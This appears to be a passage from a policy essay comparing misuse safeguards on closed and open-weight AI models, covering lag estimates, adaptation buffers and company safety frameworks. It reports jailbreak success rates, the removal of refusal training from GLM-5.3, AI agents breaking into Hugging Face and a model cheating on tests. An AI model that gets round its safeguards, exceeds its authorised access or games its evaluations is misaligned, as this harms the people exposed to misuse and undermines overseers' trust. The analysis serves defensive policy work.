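An invented example shows how the two measures combine. Suppose suppliers that screen receive 80 per cent of orders, and that the old software detects half of the altered sequences while the patched software detects 97 per cent. Half of the attackers know a supplier that doesn't screen and order from it. The others each have an 80 per cent chance of choosing a supplier that screens. Each attacker places one order, and suppliers refuse everything their software detects. The table gives the share of attackers who get what they ordered.

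| | Old software | Patched software |
|---|---|---|
| Some suppliers don't screen: attackers who know one | 100% | 100% |
| Some suppliers don't screen: attackers who don't | 60% | 22% |
| Some suppliers don't screen: all attackers | 80% | 61% |
| Every supplier screens: all attackers | 50% | 3% |

The patch lowers the attackers' overall success rate by 19 percentage points while some suppliers don't screen, and by 47 points once all of them do. Universal screening lowers it by 30 points with the old software and 58 with the new. As in the timing argument, each measure helps more when the other is in place, but the patch helps even without universal screening because some attackers don't know which suppliers don't screen.

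If every attacker knew of an unscreened supplier, the patch would have no effect until every supplier screened orders. There would still be little reason to delay it, because patching existing software costs far less than running a screening programme. If a new law then required all suppliers to screen, those new to screening could install the improved version from the start. If work on the patch began only when the law took effect, altered sequences would get past the old software until the patch was ready.

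The main argument against acting early is that the patch may become outdated. If universal screening takes five years, design software will have changed by then, and the 2025 version of the patch may miss many new sequences. The developers would have to keep updating it for those five years. During that time, it would help against attackers who don't know which suppliers to avoid.

Mandatory screening would also help with the problem of owners who wait for each other. A supplier that screens pays staff to investigate flagged orders and may lose impatient customers to one that doesn't. Free screening software doesn't remove those costs. A rule for all suppliers would end that disadvantage within one country. Inspectors would have to check that suppliers investigate flagged orders, because a supplier could install excellent software and still ship the orders it flags.

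Even if screening covered every supplier, an attacker could improve the odds by ordering repeatedly. If each order had an independent 3 per cent chance of getting through, ten orders would give about a 26 per cent chance of at least one success. But the first order would have a 97 per cent chance of alerting a supplier, which could warn the others and the police. As in Lohn's model of attackers who learn, much of the protection would come from what defenders do after a failed attempt. Suppliers would lose that protection if they refused an order and took no further action.

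## Safeguards when rival and open-weight models lack them

Unlike DNA screening, a safeguard on an AI model applies only to people who use that model. Someone it refuses can turn to a rival's model or an open-weight one. The value of a filter on the best closed model therefore depends largely on how much less capable the best open models are.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into an index of general ability. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

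The UK's AI Security Institute found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The table adds five other estimates. Two come from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. One comes from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The other two, from October 2025 and October 2026, come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

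| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4 to 7 months |
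| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

All the estimates are well under a year, but they don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed, while Epoch's newer estimates are no shorter than its older ones. The estimates use different tests and models, so differences of a month or two between them mean little.

Even on one index, a single model's lag is hard to estimate precisely. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which covers nearly the whole gap between the scores of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6.

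### Scores and dangerous ability

An open model that trails the frontier by four months in general ability may trail by more or less in the ability an attacker wants. Developers choose what to train for, and Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models on one test of that skill. CAISI had already found that its predecessor was two months closer to the frontier in cyber ability than in general ability.

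An average score can also hide a model's failure at the step that matters most. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a newer open model, on 41 flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). It scored 32 per cent for progress towards a working exploit, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target. The best closed models achieved that outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Someone who needed a complete exploit would have got much less from Kimi K3 than its score suggests.

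That gap may not have lasted long. GLM-5.3 came out the next month, and Anthropic found that on one benchmark it built complete exploits nearly as often as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's own closed model from April (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3, but GLM-5.3 also did better than any other open model that the security company Irregular had tested. It refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026).

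Some test results may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If Epoch's general estimate of four months needed the full correction, it would become nearly eight. But the private tests may overstate the gap, because people often run them through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions of open models. In one of Irregular's tests, code that GLM-5.3 had memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so this doesn't show that the true lag is longer.

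Running the best open models also takes equipment that most people lack. Mozilla lists the hardware for Kimi K3 as 64 or more specialised chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of a popular index, and the best that fits on one chip scores 23 points below. An attacker can rent a larger model from a hosting company, but the host may be able to see what the attacker is doing. The hardware obstacle shrinks with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

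None of the estimates covers biological or chemical weapons, the subjects Anthropic built its filters for. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. CAISI did ask GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it measured how often and in how much detail the model answered, not whether the answers were correct.

CAISI's capability tests also used American models with their filters switched off, and an attacker can't switch them off. If the filters hold, his best tool is the open model, and its lag behind the American models shows how much capability the filters keep from him, but if he can get past them, he already has the better model.

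### What a six-month lead is worth

A filter on a closed model can delay attackers even if an open model will soon catch up. *Safeguards in 2025+* (Davies, 2025) gives this as the reason to strengthen closed models when strong open ones exist, so that defenders stay ahead and society has time to prepare. This requires safeguards that are cheap and convenient enough for developers to adopt, and defenders need early access to the models. AISI made much the same argument in 2026, calling the lag before open models catch up "preparation time".

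Suppose a closed model can find flaws in hospital software that no earlier model could, and an open model matches it six months later. Hospitals and their suppliers need nine months to repair the flaws. The table shows how long attackers can use the new ability before the repairs are finished.

| Filter on the closed model | Repairs start | Repairs finish | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At release | Month 9 | 9 |
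| Holds | At release | Month 9 | 3 |
| Holds | When the open model appears | Month 15 | 9 |
| Fails after two months | At release | Month 9 | 7 |
| Holds, but also hinders defenders | At release | Month 12 | 6 |

With a six-month lead, the filter cuts the exposure from nine months to three if repairs start at once. If everyone waits for the open model before starting repairs, the exposure still lasts nine months but begins later. With an immediate start, a four-month lead would leave five months of exposure, and a seven-month lead would leave two.

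Something like the last row has happened. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help investigate because the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, according to Axios. In the example, a filter loses half of its benefit if it lengthens repairs by three months, so early access for defenders may be worth as much as a stronger filter.

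The filter's protection is limited to six months only against attackers who are able and willing to switch to the open model. It still stops anyone who doesn't know about that model or can't run it. Filters on each new closed model can also provide another six months of protection, but only against attackers who need abilities that open models still lack.

### Adaptation buffers

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous AI from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, responded in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that terrorists may soon be able to use AI for catastrophic attacks, but thinks that trying to keep such models from them indefinitely would fail. She calls the period before an ability becomes widely available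 an "adaptation buffer".

Toner's reason is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Training the best model takes ever more computing power, so governments can track the few organisations able to do it. But a terrorist only needs a model good enough for the attack. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land. Over time, controls on a fixed ability would have to become more intrusive, and they would still be less effective.

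She would use the buffer to make society harder to hurt. Her examples include better security at power and water companies, screening of DNA orders, disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines that work against many viruses. She calls these sketches because she is not an expert in either field. She also supports modest measures to lengthen the buffer, such as delaying open releases and forecasting dangerous abilities.

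Forecasting matters more now that the measured lags are short. A company can tighten its network security within six months, but a universal flu vaccine takes years to develop. If a defence takes three years to build and the buffer lasts six months, work has to begin two and a half years before the closed model appears. Toner wrote that the forecast was already clear for models that help novices make known pathogens, and that preparation should start.

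She doesn't claim that preparation will always be enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A shared model can also help attackers sooner than defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of the research group SaferAI pointed out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had argued that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. That is true once a defence is installed, but the hospital still has to install it.

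Toner's disagreement with advocates of nonproliferation is often smaller than it sounds. She says many of them, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two and keep China from stealing American models. Both approaches fit the worked example, where the filter creates the buffer and the repairs determine how much harm remains when it ends.

Filters may not delay capable users by even six months. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. For such attackers, the row in which the filter fails early is the realistic one. Filters delay novices the longest, and novices also most need a model's help with biology. A professional hacker, by contrast, may have both the skill to get past a filter and the most use for the model behind it.

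### The case for open models at the frontier

Others object to using the buffer as a reason to hold open models back. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, accepts that filters and restricted access measurably reduce some risks, and that developers can't withdraw an open model if they discover a danger after release. But it argues that many others share the task of managing risk with the developer, including banks that block payments, security companies that repair flaws and suppliers that control dangerous materials. If those layers work, a dangerous answer from an open model doesn't have to lead to an attack.

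The commentary also argues that the public would lose out if the best models were always closed. Hospitals, small businesses and governments would have to rent them from a few companies, and couldn't inspect them properly, adapt them freely or keep their data entirely private. It concludes that open models should be legal by default, and that anyone who wants restrictions should first produce strong evidence of harm. It would accept a duty to get outside testing before release and to record the reasons for releasing a model.

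It relied partly on the claim that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That claim is no longer convincing for hacking. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. The evidence is less clear for biology. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its safety policy, said its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but that a long laboratory trial had given ambiguous results.

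The commentary and Toner disagree mainly about how to treat that uncertainty. Toner favours a lag of months or years between closed and open models because it gives time to prepare. The commentary opposes enforcing one because it would certainly disadvantage every user to prevent a harm that may not happen. Hugging Face's experience partly supports the commentary, since an open model can help defenders when closed ones refuse. But it doesn't show that the open model has to be at the frontier, because GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber.

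### What companies do about rivals' gaps

A company's safety policy has to cover the case where a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry. The policy calls for risk reports that describe the difference between the two. The company also assesses both marginal risk and the absolute risk if everyone followed its practices.

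Anthropic made this change partly because it doubted that one company could meet the highest standards in its old policy. It cites a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and said it would likely need government help. Anthropic also says that governments have acted slowly on AI safety and that its tests can rarely prove a model has passed a danger threshold.

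The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce that it is relaxing them and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

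The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes some of its measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they do much less good if other developers don't apply them. It adds that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures.

All three policies recognise that a safeguard does less good when rivals lack it. The worry is that each company will cite the others and none will act. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, attackers can switch freely between them, and 30 serious attacks a year succeed with the models' help. Each company can truthfully say that closing its own gap would prevent no attacks, so each reports a marginal risk of zero. Yet the companies could prevent all 30 attacks by closing their gaps together.

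Under Anthropic's definition of absolute risk, each company would report 30 instead. That figure measures how much the companies could prevent together, but not whether one company acting alone would prevent anything. Readers need both figures, because reporting only the earlier one leaves the problem out of every company's report, while reporting only the absolute figure can make a safeguard seem more useful than it is when rivals lack it.

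OpenAI's conditions limit the danger without removing it. Suppose a jailbreak costs $10,000 on the models of several careful companies, and a rival releases an equally capable model that costs $100 to break. One careful company could weaken its safeguards until a jailbreak costs $200, since attackers can already break the rival's model for $100, and the others could then do the same. If they all had a rule like OpenAI's, none could make its safeguards weaker than the weakest rival's, but all could end up with safeguards nearly as weak.

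So far the leading companies haven't all dropped to that level, as the differences in FAR.AI's tests show. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like its own within months, and that some companies have since built filters for biological weapons. This is Anthropic's own account of its influence, and the companies may have had other reasons, such as their reputations or the prospect of regulation.

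The worry seems more justified for expensive measures. Anthropic introduced its current filters on its own, at what it calls reasonable cost, but has moved the most demanding protections into its recommendations for everyone, as the weakest-link game would predict. A rule covering all developers could help, but the White House's new voluntary framework for reviewing models excludes open models, according to The Next Web.

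Citing a rival's missing safeguards can still be reasonable. Once the weights of GLM-5.3 are public, nobody can withdraw them, so a filter that blocks only help GLM-5.3 already gives will do little against people who can run that model. The company might do better to focus on what its newest model can do that GLM-5.3 can't. To rely on this argument, it would have to show that GLM-5.3 gives equivalent help with the particular harm, and it can't do that with the general lag estimates.

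### Safeguards inside open-weight models

Developers could also make open-weight models harder to misuse. They have fewer ways to do so, because filters, monitoring and account bans all require control over how people reach the model. They can train the model to refuse, but a user who has the weights can undo the training. According to Kumari, Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of the model's ability.

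An attacker often doesn't need to go that far. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used published jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build exploits without giving a reason. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The testers used only prompts, so these results are a lower bound on the risk of misuse. Refusals of this kind may stop someone who downloads the model and simply asks for help.

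A developer can delay the release instead. According to Axios, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. In the hospital example, two extra weeks would reduce the exposure from three months to two and a half. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the model after the release.

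A third approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by further training on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the subject, over ten times what earlier methods had withstood. It added less than 1 per cent to the computation for training.

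This protection differs from refusal training because a user can't uncover knowledge that the model never learned. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a user with a good search tool might regain much of the help that filtering removed. The models were also very small by 2026 standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science.

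Filtering is probably less useful against hacking, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. Removing that knowledge would make the model worse at ordinary programming and at defence. Z.ai instead trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks and presented this as a benefit to defenders.

Attackers can also substitute one open model for another, so one developer's filtering delays them only until the next unfiltered model is released. Suppose three developers would release open models with a dangerous biological ability 6, 8 and 12 months after the first closed model with that ability. If only the first developer filters its training data, attackers wait two more months. If only the second does, they wait no longer, because they already have the first developer's model. If the first two filter, attackers wait until month 12. If all three filter, attackers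 wait until someone else trains a model with the ability and releases it without filtering.

AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees the safety of open models, although several together could meaningfully reduce the risk. Developers have to apply each of them before releasing a model. People who already have an older model can keep using it, so filtering future models can withhold only abilities that no open model yet has.
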